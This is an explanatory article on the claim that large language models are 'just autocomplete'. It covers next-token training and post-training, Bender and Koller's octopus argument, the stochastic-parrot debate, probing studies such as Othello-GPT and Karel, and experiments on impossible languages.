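# "Just autocomplete": the view that large language models do not understand

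## What the claim says and how language models are trained

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Their answers read as though they understood the question. Many linguists, journalists and scientists hold that the models do not understand it and only continue the text with likely words, much as a phone's keyboard suggests how to finish a message. This position, here called the autocomplete view, covers several related arguments. Its adherents disagree about what the models lack and why, and some would not accept the word "just" in "just autocomplete".

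Tyler Austin Harper made the popular version of the claim in *The Atlantic* on 6 June 2025, in "What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works". Harper argued that language models write without thinking, by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". The blogger jsr6720 quoted the line in *AI and the man behind the curtain* and commented that talk of statistically chained words oversimplifies but "does quickly get at the heart of the matter". Kelsey Piper, who attacked the article in 2026 in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, quotes a stronger statement from Harper, that the models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all". "Cannot" and "will not" cover models that nobody has built yet, and a description of how today's models produce text is not enough on its own to show that those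 models won't understand anything.

The view has persisted as the models have improved. Mandal and Sengupta (2026), in *Beyond Big Data*, write that a phone's suggested next word shows the central mechanism behind ChatGPT. They grant that large models predict with remarkable accuracy, but object to people mistaking usefulness for understanding, especially in schools. Norman Lewis, in spiked's *What everyone gets wrong about AI* (2026), objects to writers saying that machines think, reason and hallucinate before any machine has demonstrated understanding or intention. He would replace "hallucination" with "unsupported output". The linguist Emily Bender, whom Lewis cites, rejects the term "artificial intelligence" itself, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She classifies language models as "synthetic media generating machines".

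### Predicting the next token

All of these writers appeal to how language models work. To build one, developers start with an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number. The numbers are arbitrary labels, and emoji would work as well. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a complete miniature language model in 200 lines of code in February 2026. In *microgpt*, he explains that a common word such as "the" is one token, a rare word splits into several, and a large model has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens.

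Given a stretch of text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, illustrate this step with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write, the system picks one token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

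The model usually draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, because always picking the most likely token produces generic and repetitive prose. The probabilities are often adjusted first to favour the more likely tokens. In the textbook's example, one common setting raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59.

The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, which start out random. Training changes them so that the token that actually comes next in the training text gets a higher probability. The measure of failure is the loss. For a single token it is

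loss = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token and ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that the training text contains "three plus three is six" and the model has reached the word "is". (The numbers here are invented.) If it gave "six" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.105. If it gave "six" only 0.1, the loss is 2.303, some twenty-two times as much. A probability of 1 would cost nothing, and as *p* falls towards zero the loss grows without limit. Only the actual token enters the formula. In the bad case, it makes no difference to the loss whether the other 0.9 went to "seven" or to "banana".

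The training software averages the loss over many tokens. For each parameter, it works out whether a small increase would raise or lower that average, then shifts the parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It then repeats this on more text. Karpathy's miniature has 4,192 parameters and trains on about 32,000 first names, with single letters as tokens. Its loss starts at about 3.3, the same as blind guessing among 27 tokens (26 letters and a marker for the start and end of a name). After 1,000 rounds the loss is about 2.37, equivalent to guessing among roughly eleven. By then the program produces plausible names that are not real, such as "karia" and "vialan". According to Karpathy, ChatGPT uses the same core loop at a vastly greater scale, with further training added.

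What a model can learn this way depends on what the text makes predictable. In examples from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, some arithmetic helps a model predict the end of "The square root of 4 is", and some literary history helps with "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". From many sentences like "The professor said that he", a model may learn to associate professors with men. They call all of this "knowledge about language and the world". Someone who holds the autocomplete view can agree that training works this way and still object to the word "knowledge".

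The comparison with a phone's autocomplete is fair in that both predict the next word. Jurafsky and Martin call a large language model "just a (much) larger version" of older word predictors. But those older systems used only the previous word or few words, while a large model can use thousands or tens of thousands.

### From base model to chatbot

The first stage produces a base model, which Karpathy calls "a document completer, not a chatbot". Developers turn it into a chatbot through post-training. They first continue training it, with the same loss, on sample conversations and on instructions paired with good responses. Then they use reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, which are scored by people, another model or an automatic check, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. The model is now trained to produce responses that score well, rather than to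 predict the token an author wrote, as it was in the first stage.

Piper's reply to Harper relies on that difference. Piper installed GPT-2, a small and old base model from OpenAI, on a laptop and typed in "who was the president in 1880". A chatbot would answer the question, but GPT-2 continued the sentence with "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year" and more text in the style of a history textbook, with no basis in fact. When Piper added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 continued that text too, with a story about a Mrs. Taylor who buried the question among old documents. Claude, given the same request, tried to do what Piper asked and wrote a poem, though not a good one, about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president that year.

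Piper concludes from this that "just predicts the next word" misleads people about the systems they use. Piper borrows Joseph Heath's term "highbrow misinformation" for statements that are rarely literally false but still mislead well-read people. Piper considers Harper's sentence worse than that, because it is false of ChatGPT. It would be more accurate to call a chatbot a machine that interprets text and finds the response its creators would most approve of.

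A commenter on the article in The Argument disagreed, writing, "All LLMs in all stages of production are next token predictors." The commenter argued that post-training shifts the probabilities but does not change the mechanism, and that almost all the information in the finished system was already in the base model.

The commenter is right about the mechanism, since a post-trained model still gives probabilities to tokens and emits them one at a time. Piper's demonstration is also weaker than it looks, because GPT-2, which Piper concedes is a very weak predictor, differs from Claude in size as well as in post-training. A base model can answer questions if the text makes an answer the natural continuation. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the text is "Q:", a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and "A:", and the likely next tokens are "Charles" and then "Darwin". So the demonstration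 cannot support Piper's further claim that almost all the intelligent behaviour of these systems comes from the later stages, though the commenter offers no evidence for the opposite claim.

Piper makes a good point about the word "likely". A chatbot asked for grammatical English that is as surprising as possible will supply some. The model still treats those tokens as probable given the request, but most readers will take Harper to mean words that people usually write. After post-training, "likely" means likely for a system that developers have trained to give approved answers, and the phrase "predicts the next word" omits this further training.

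### What "next-token predictor" describes

People disagree partly because they use "next-token predictor" to mean different things. The term can describe how developers trained a model. That description is complete for a base model, but it omits the reinforcement learning used to train a chatbot.

"Autocomplete" can also describe how a model delivers its output, one token at a time, which is true of both ChatGPT and GPT-2. But this tells us little about how the model works out what to write, just as knowing that a novelist types one character at a time tells us little about how the novelist plans a plot.

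Or it can describe what the model computes between reading the text and giving the probabilities. Saying that a model *just* predicts tokens suggests that it contains only a record of which words tend to follow which. The training method and the form of the output don't determine whether this is true. In the sum example, one program might store every sum in its training text and look up the answer, while another might add. Both could give "six" a probability of 0.9 and incur the same loss of 0.105. But they would differ on a sum that wasn't in the training text, and a researcher who examined how they worked would find different computations.

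Karpathy's 200 lines of code set out in full how to turn text into tokens, compute the loss and adjust the parameters. They don't include the finished parameters, of which large models have hundreds of billions, so someone can know the whole training procedure without knowing what the trained model computes. *A.I. Isn't People*, a 2026 newsletter piece from Today in Tabs, mistakenly cites the code as proof that humanity understands the models perfectly well. It does so to rebut a journalist who had written that large language models are black boxes and that we don't really understand how they work. Karpathy is more careful, saying that no magic is happening and that "whether this constitutes 'understanding' is up to you".

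### How many people hold the view

Most American adults do not think of AI as autocomplete. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 of them, weighted to represent the country, what an AI system is doing when it responds to a prompt. According to Mishra's analysis of the full data in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), only 28% chose "guessing what words should come next based on patterns it learned", which Mishra counts as the correct answer. Another 45% thought that the system looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% that a person in the background writes each answer. Regular users were no more likely than others to answer correctly.

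This is relevant to Piper's charge. As Mishra points out, people who think a chatbot is a database of checked facts will trust it too much. Telling them that "it predicts the next word" is a useful correction, but the same description misleads people who want to know what the systems can do.

The best evidence of what researchers believe is older. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. The analysis covered 327 respondents who had each co-authored at least two recent papers in the field, about 5% of those eligible. They split almost exactly in half over the statement that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The statement was about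 a possible model, so a person could agree with it and still think that no model in 2022 understood anything.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) collected 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025 from several fields, including linguistics and neuroscience. Of the respondents, 29% agreed that "current LLM-based systems are intelligent". Senior researchers were the most sceptical career group, with about 77% disagreeing, while a small majority of students agreed. Yet only about a third of respondents ticked language understanding as something that current systems lack. Højer and colleagues read this as a change since the even split in the 2022 survey. The comparison is shaky because the two surveys put different questions to different groups, and respondents who left the box unticked did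 not necessarily think that the models understand. Both samples were self-selected, and both surveys predate the current models.

### The arguments behind the claim

Bender, who coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" with her co-authors, debated whether language models understand with Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on 25 March 2025. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises the event. Bender argued that human understanding draws on context and cues from the speaker, whereas a language model trains only on the form of words. She said a chatbot's output makes sense only because the reader interprets it. She called the claim that models understand extraordinary, and said nobody can check it while companies hide the training data, because good answers may show only how closely a system models that data.

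Bubeck, lead author on a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in a language model, replied that understanding "is in the eye of the beholder" and comes in degrees. Bubeck pointed to rapid progress in mathematics, but said that one can judge how deep a system's understanding goes only by probing it in conversation, not from benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems. Bubeck also suggested asking whether a chatbot has helped its user to understand something, which is a sensible question about a tool but not the question the programme was discussing. The two speakers disagreed about what understanding is and what would count as evidence of it, and neither's case depended on whether the models emit one token at a time.

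Bender argues that a language model cannot learn what words mean from text alone, because meaning connects words to something outside the text. If the argument is sound, more text and more computing power will not help.

Noam Chomsky's argument, best known from a 2023 op-ed, is that a system may predict sentences very well without explaining why human languages have the structure they have, or how children learn them from so little. Linguists still make versions of this argument. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald published an optimistic article about what language models offer linguistics, and the University of Maryland's *Maryland responds on linguistics and LLMs* (2026) lists several critical replies. In one of them, Sathvik Nair and Colin Phillips argue that explaining how people predict words takes more than probabilities from a machine. One could accept all of this and still think that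 the models understand what they read, since a child understands language without explaining it.

Many commentators instead base their argument on the models' mistakes. Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, describes a school problem about a boy who picks kiwis, which adds the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. When researchers at Apple tried such variations in 2025, every model they tested did substantially worse than on the original problems. This argument, unlike Bender's, depends on how the models perform, so better models could weaken it. It also requires the premise that a system which understood the problem would not make such mistakes. People make them too, a point Scott Alexander builds on in his satire "What Is Man, That Thou Art Mindful Of Him?".

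## Bender's argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Better models may well stop getting the kiwi problem wrong, but *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) made an argument that no improvement of that kind could refute. Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, were writing about BERT and GPT-2, prominent models of the time, but their argument covers "any system trained only on the task of string prediction", however large.

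They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, the bytes in a text file or the movements of a signer's hands. Meaning connects form to something outside language. They write it as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things that people want to get across or get done when they speak. M contains every pair (*e*, *i*) such that a speaker can use the expression *e* to evoke the intent *i*. Understanding is the process of getting back from *e* to *i*.

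To work out what a speaker means, a listener combines an expression's conventional meaning, which stays the same wherever people use it, with guesses about the speaker's situation and state of mind. For example, a guest who hears that one should never invite two "China trips" to the same party has to work out that a "China trip" means a person who has recently been to China.

The argument then runs as follows:

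1. To understand an expression is to recover the communicative intent behind it.
2. Communicative intents, and the things they are about, lie outside language.
3. The training data of a language model contain only expressions.
4. Data that contain only one side of a relation do not carry enough information to learn the relation.
5. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also appeal to research on children, because people often assume that children learn language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart after short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from recordings. Children seem to need another person who is paying attention to the same thing they are. This is good evidence about how children learn but weaker evidence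 about machines, which train on far more words than any child hears.

### The octopus and the Java program

The paper is best known for a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies to A accurately. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

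O handles small talk well because it only has to be coherent. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks for suggestions. O does not know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and could not build the catapult. But the message resembles earlier ones, so O sends what B usually said in reply to those, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this as a sensible reply, but only because A supplies all of its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what A means, and Bender and Koller say this is where it would fail the test. GPT-2 replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when they gave it the same plea.

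The story shows what O lacks but does not prove that O would fail, since Bender and Koller decide what O can say about the bear. A reader who thinks O could have learned from years of messages what people do with sticks will expect a different ending.

Their second test is cleaner because it uses Java, a programming language in which a program's meaning is easy to define as a function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose developers train a language model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model gets only the code, with no sample inputs or outputs and no compiler, the software that translates code for a machine to run. The developers then ask the model to run a program. Bender and Koller call this "patently unfair" and use the unfairness to make their argument. They argue that a model that had learned what Java means could run the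 program, but that the code alone lacks the information the model would need to learn that meaning.

### The stochastic parrot

The famous phrase "stochastic parrot" came eight months later, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper mostly warns about other problems, including the energy that ever larger models consume and training sets too big for anyone to document. One passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, "without any reference to meaning".

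In the same passage, Bender and her co-authors go further than the 2020 argument. They deny that a language model intends anything by its text, that the text rests on "any model of the world", and that the system takes account of what its readers think or know. Salvaggio (2026), in *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading, finds the denial about readers the hardest to accept, because an industry now tunes these systems to an imagined reader. Salvaggio takes the denial about the world to mean that models reflect how people talk, not how things currently stand.

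Two of the paper's authors returned to the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2026. Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the original as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", published a post in March titled *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Mitchell distinguishes language models from the larger AI systems that companies build on them, and does not count those systems as parrots. She still applies the metaphor to the language model itself, which learns to "parrot smaller spans of text" according to how likely they are to come next.

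In her own post in May, Bender wrote that "stochastic parrot" is a description, not a hypothesis, and that she does not say "just". She also allowed that a model trained on both images and text may meet her definition of meaning, though in an "extremely thin" way. The disclaimer about "just" is a little hard to reconcile with the phrase "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete", which *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* quotes from *The AI Con*, her 2025 book with Alex Hanna.

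### Which systems the argument covers

Bender and Koller's 2020 argument is narrower than people who cite it tend to assume. They explicitly exclude models that developers train further for another task, such as reading comprehension. Data for such tasks specify how pieces of text relate in meaning, for instance that one sentence follows from another, and a good enough learner "might learn some aspects of meaning" from them. Bender and Koller say much the same about text paired with photographs and about recorded conversations that include signs of whether the listener understood.

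By that standard, the argument does not cover today's chatbots, because they have been post-trained. People who rate a model's answers judge partly whether each answer did what the user wanted, which provides information about intent. Tests that run the code a model writes provide information about what that code does. Many current models also train on images. A commenter under the LessWrong essay thinks the parrot metaphor was accurate for models that had only learned to predict text, but agrees that it "no longer applies" after post-training.

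A system can fall outside the argument and still not understand anything. Bender and Koller warned that extra training can teach a model quirks of the data instead of meaning. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score dropped to chance when researchers added versions of the items with one part negated. A rating also gives limited information, since it shows which of two answers somebody preferred but nothing directly about things in the world, such as coconuts. Still, once training data include more than form, the question is how much meaning a system has learned, and an argument from principle cannot settle that.

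Bender and Koller themselves mention a gap in the argument that exists even for base models. The Java code on GitHub includes unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a function gives the expected result for a given input. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if its developer has equipped it to identify and interpret them. They count that as partial grounding.

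In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), Julian Michael, who later led the 2022 survey of language researchers, disputes the condition. Michael points out that a typical unit test contains a function, an input and then the correct output, so a model can predict the output well only by working out what the function does to the input. The model needs no special instruction about unit tests, because predicting their outputs is ordinary next-token prediction. This seems right, and it means that a pure language model trained on realistic data might pass the Java test. Java is an easy case, though, because programmers can write out a program's inputs and outputs as text, which they can't do with a physical object such as a coconut.

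### Whether the argument predicts anything

Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", because it cannot connect what it says to the world. Koller repeated the point in an online discussion at the conference, which Michael quotes, saying that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" that such a learner has not learned meaning.

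One of Bender and Koller's predictions soon failed. In an appendix, they gave GPT-2 some simple arithmetic, which it got wrong, and wrote that such problems were beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". Michael reports that within weeks the blogger Gwern Branwen had put their questions to GPT-3, then a base model without post-training, and it got the arithmetic right. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a short guide to teaching the debate, also cites later work in which researchers taught small language models to add. Guerzhoy concludes that if there are barriers to learning about the world from such data, nobody understands them well. GPT-3's advice about the bear was less impressive. Branwen had to engineer the prompt carefully, which Michael thinks rather supported Bender and Koller.

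Some translation programs train on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to connect them. Bender and Koller write that if these programs ever matched ones trained on real translations, that would also seem to contradict their conclusion. But they then suggest that accurate translation might not require understanding after all. A critic could say the same about any task, and a critic who always does so is no longer making predictions.

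Bender's 2026 statement that no empirical hypothesis is at stake is therefore narrower than the position in the 2020 paper, though she was already leaning that way. In the conference discussion she wrote that the point "isn't really whether O could fool A" but what is missing from O's input. Michael also reads the octopus test as an illustration, not a diagnostic. He adds that the prediction was always very weak, because it was only that the system would fail some test, and no list of passed tests can refute that. Bender can consistently hold the narrower position, but her argument then gives no reason to expect a chatbot to fail at some task, though people often cite it for that purpose.

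### Meaning as a role among concepts

Other critics reject the argument's definition of meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus test assumes words get their meaning from the things they refer to. Many meaningful terms refer to nothing that anyone could point at. "Justice" is abstract and no "aphid-sized accordion" exists, yet people understand both terms. Even "postage stamp" does not depend on a particular kind of object, since a country could print its stamps on clear glass, or sell and track them entirely online. Something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered.

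On this view, known as conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, here payment, letters and delivery. Text contains much evidence of these relations because the people who wrote it were using them. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning them from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon. They cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colour, roughly which colours are close to each other. In later work, models needed only a few examples to match that structure to the structure of real colours.

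Michael had imagined something similar for the octopus. In his example, O has learned where every colour word falls between light and dark, between warm and cool and so on, without knowing what "light" or "warm" means. O then swims to the surface, and A demonstrates those few basic words. O can now use "lavender" correctly without having seen anyone apply it to an object. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

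Bender and Koller expected critics to redefine meaning as a relation between form and some deeper structure, a relation that a system could perhaps learn from form. They reply that this cannot be meaning, because equating the two "ignores a core function of language", which is to convey communicative intents. They grant that such structure reflects meaning, but only weakly. Bender still holds this view. A heading in her February 2026 lecture, *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, reads "The meaning is not in the text". Her example is a person who wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella, asks if it is raining, and is told yes. When the person concludes, "so you do think I should take my umbrella", the other replies, "I didn't say that." The words alone don't settle what the second person meant to advise.

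Piantadosi and Hill's examples are weaker objections than they suppose, because Bender and Koller define meaning by communicative intent rather than reference, and say that intents can concern abstract or purely hypothetical worlds. Their definition therefore covers justice and tiny accordions. Piantadosi and Hill reply more directly when they discuss intention. They argue that if a model turns an internal representation of a situation into words, then in one sense it intends what the words express. They also thought that models probably do some rudimentary planning of what to write, and researchers have since found a model planning its rhymes.

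Conceptual roles may not be enough on their own either. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) points out that even theories which place meaning in the inferences people draw need some contact with the world, such as somebody pointing and saying "this is a cat". That contact might be second-hand. People today can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has kept using his name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Mandelkern and Linzen's proposal that language models inherit reference in much the same way, by being trained on what the community writes. But Bender could accept this and still object that referring to Peano is not the same as wanting to tell somebody something about him.

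### Othello and Karel

The testable step in Bender's argument is her claim that seeing one side of a relation is not enough to learn it. But scientists regularly infer things they cannot observe. Guerzhoy compares the octopus to early astronomers, who arrived at a theory of the planets only by watching lights move across the sky. Countless theories of life on the islands would fit the messages in the cable, but the octopus could prefer the simplest.

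Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for this kind of inference in Othello, a board game small enough for the results to be checked exactly. Two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 grid and flip any of the opponent's discs that they trap in a line. The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, using a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They did not give it the rules or tell it which squares are neighbours. After the model had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

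Bender and Koller had argued that a learner without access to meaning could keep up a conversation forever only by memorising infinitely many exchanges. But Othello-GPT was not memorising games. Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which removed about a quarter of all possible games, and it still made illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

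The researchers trained probes, which are small separate programs that predict a fact from a model's internal activity, in this case whether a given square is empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong about 1.7% of squares, compared with roughly 26% for probes of an untrained network. A probe might detect information that the model never uses, so the team also changed the internal activity until the probe detected a disc of the opposite colour. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

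Simpler probes, which can only add up weighted signals, had done badly at this, with errors above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda et al., 2023) found that they work well if they classify pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. The model tracks the board from the point of view of the player whose turn it is.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a system trained on form can learn only patterns in form. The board appears nowhere in the training data, and the model came to represent it because doing so helps predict the next move. The result also undercuts the 2021 claim that a language model's output cannot rest on any model of the world, at least when that world is a 64-square board. But it does not show that the octopus could learn what "coconut" means. The researchers supplied the link between the model's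 internal states and an actual board when they trained their probes, and a list of random moves has no communicative intent behind it for the model to recover.

Later work has strengthened the finding and shown some of its limits. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves. With the full set of random games, every model chose illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to 3–6%, and on the smaller set of real tournament games it was 22–37%. Yuan and Søgaard also matched the internal states of different models without using paired examples. They report accuracy of up to 99% and present this as a counter-example to Bender and Koller. The result is good evidence that different models learn much the same structure, but the method only matches models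 trained on moves to each other, so it does not show a connection to anything outside the game's notation.

Charles Jin and Martin Rinard's *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (2024) comes closer to the Java test. Jin and Rinard trained a language model on randomly generated programs in Karel, a simple language for steering a robot around a grid, and probed it for the state of the robot and the grid partway through each program. The training text never described these intermediate states, yet the probes recovered them more accurately as training went on. By the end, 92.4% of the programs the model wrote were correct. To check that the probes had not simply learned Karel themselves, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings and trained new probes to find the states that would result. The new probes did worse, which suggests that the model's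 internal states encode what the commands actually do.

However, the training text included inputs and outputs, since several examples of the grid's starting and final states came before each program. The study therefore does not refute Bender and Koller's Java test, in which the model is given only code. It is closer to the case of the unit tests, which they accepted as partial grounding. On that narrower point the study supports Michael, because the model learned to use the examples through next-token prediction, without any special mechanism for interpreting them.

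A model can predict accurately without forming such a representation. In a 2025 study of planetary orbits, a model predicted the planets' paths very well but did not learn the law of gravity that produces them.

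## Chomsky's argument that prediction is not explanation

In the 2023 *New York Times* op-ed *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull, who worked for a technology company, argued that successful prediction falls short of explanation. Their example is an apple dropped from someone's hand. "The apple falls" describes what happened, and "The apple will fall if I open my hand" predicts it. An explanation adds that any such object would fall, and that the apple would not have fallen but for gravity. It covers cases that nobody has observed and rules some of them out. They call this "the most critical capacity of any intelligence" and hold that machine learning lacks it, because such systems only describe and predict.

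They draw the same contrast between children and language models. A child builds a grammar unconsciously, quickly and from very little data. Chomsky has long argued that children can do this because they are born with a universal grammar, which limits the languages they can learn. ChatGPT, they write, is "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" that searches hundreds of terabytes of data for correlations. Chomsky and his colleagues argue that nothing limits what such programs can learn, so the programs learn humanly possible and humanly impossible languages "with equal facility". They add that the programs can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round, but people can learn both too.

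The op-ed ends by criticising ChatGPT on moral grounds. Watumull asked it whether it would be moral to terraform Mars (make the planet habitable). ChatGPT gave arguments on both sides and, when pressed for its own view, replied that an AI has no personal perspective. Chomsky and colleagues write that it summarises the standard arguments "by a kind of super-autocomplete", and they liken its refusal to take a stand to the banality of evil. But they also say that ChatGPT's programmers had restricted what it could contribute on controversial subjects. The replies may therefore show only what OpenAI had trained it to say, which is poor evidence of what a language model cannot do.

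The op-ed claims both that models learn differently from people and that there are things models cannot do. The first claim could be true even if the second were false, and it has strong support. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, use a collection of about 100 million words compiled to approximate what an English-speaking child encounters. Llama 3.2, a family of models from Meta, was trained on about nine trillion tokens, according to Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*. That is tens of thousands of times as much. Children also tend to make inconsistent language more regular as they learn it. *A promise of LLMs* notes that models often do not, although adult learners do not either.

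### Possible and impossible languages

Imagine a language that makes a sentence negative by adding "not" after the fourth word. "The girl next door plays the violin" becomes "The girl next door not plays the violin", and "My brother plays the violin" becomes "My brother plays the not violin". The rule is easy to state, but linguists know of no human language with one like it. Many think no child could acquire such a language in the normal way, and they call it impossible.

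Grammatical rules in real languages depend on how words group into phrases. Hunter (2025) gives the standard example in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, an English speaker moves the third word, "will", to the front. In "The dog that will chase the cat will bark", the speaker has to move the second "will", which is the eighth word. The rule has to find the "will" of the main clause, because counting words doesn't always pick out the right one.

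If models learned counting rules as easily as the rules of real languages, their success with English would be little evidence of how people learn it. Chomsky and colleagues supported their claim of "equal facility" by linking to a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, who had tested an older type of neural network. Kallini and colleagues then ran a much larger test. They made a dozen altered versions of English and trained five copies of GPT-2 small from scratch on each, giving every copy a different random start. GPT-2 small has well under a billion parameters.

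Some versions shuffled the words of every sentence at random. Others reversed the words or shuffled them by a fixed rule that depended on the sentence's length. In the version closest to the invented example above, a marker for singular or plural came four words after the verb, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf S", where S is the marker. In the comparison version, the marker came straight after the verb.

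Kallini and colleagues measured learning by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts as well as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens. On 10,000 test sentences, real English had the lowest perplexity throughout training and randomly shuffled English the highest. Reversed English came much closer to real English, and the counting languages differed only minimally from their comparison version, which had no counting. A more sensitive test measured how much probability the models gave the marker in its proper place. It showed that the models learned to count, but more slowly and less well than they learned the version without counting.

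So "equal facility" was wrong for this model and these languages, but that doesn't show whether the models share a human limit. Hunter points out that the marker in the comparison version is right next to the verb, so the experiment compares counting four words with counting none. Linguists have observed that human languages relate distant words through phrases and never by counting. To test for that preference, the comparison version should also place the marker at a distance from the verb, but at the end of a phrase, as in "He clean the bookshelf S with glee".

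In *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, Bowers and Mitchell (2025) object that the versions that were really hard for GPT-2 to learn were random, or had a different random order for each sentence length, and would be hard for any learner. They think the versions it learned almost as easily as English matter more, because a person supposedly could not acquire them. In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) add that Kallini and colleagues had no principled reason for ranking one impossible language as more impossible than another.

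Attempts to repeat the experiment have had conflicting results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 small on 12 languages and scrambled versions of each. The model had lower perplexity on each real language than on any of its scrambled versions, except in Italian, where perplexity was slightly but not significantly lower on one scrambled version. Yet real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for the model than English with its words shuffled in groups of three. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. GPT-2 did better on the real language in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about as many as expected by chance.

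Experiments on reversed English alone have produced three different results. GPT-2 small learned it slightly less easily than ordinary English in Kallini and colleagues' experiment and slightly more easily in Ziv and colleagues'. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), the model's final loss was 1.81 on reversed English and 0.83 on ordinary English, though each figure comes from a single training run. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their different way of splitting text into tokens, or their training settings, could have affected the results, but they argue that a good measure of how easily a model learns should not be so sensitive to such choices. This is a fair point, but it weakens their own result as much as the one they dispute.

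Jia and colleagues tried larger models. The table shows how much higher, in percent, each model's perplexity was on altered English than on the comparison version. Parameter counts are in brackets.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (117 million) | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 88.2% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| Shuffle fixed by sentence length | 58.3% | 39.3% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
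| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9% | 14.5% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

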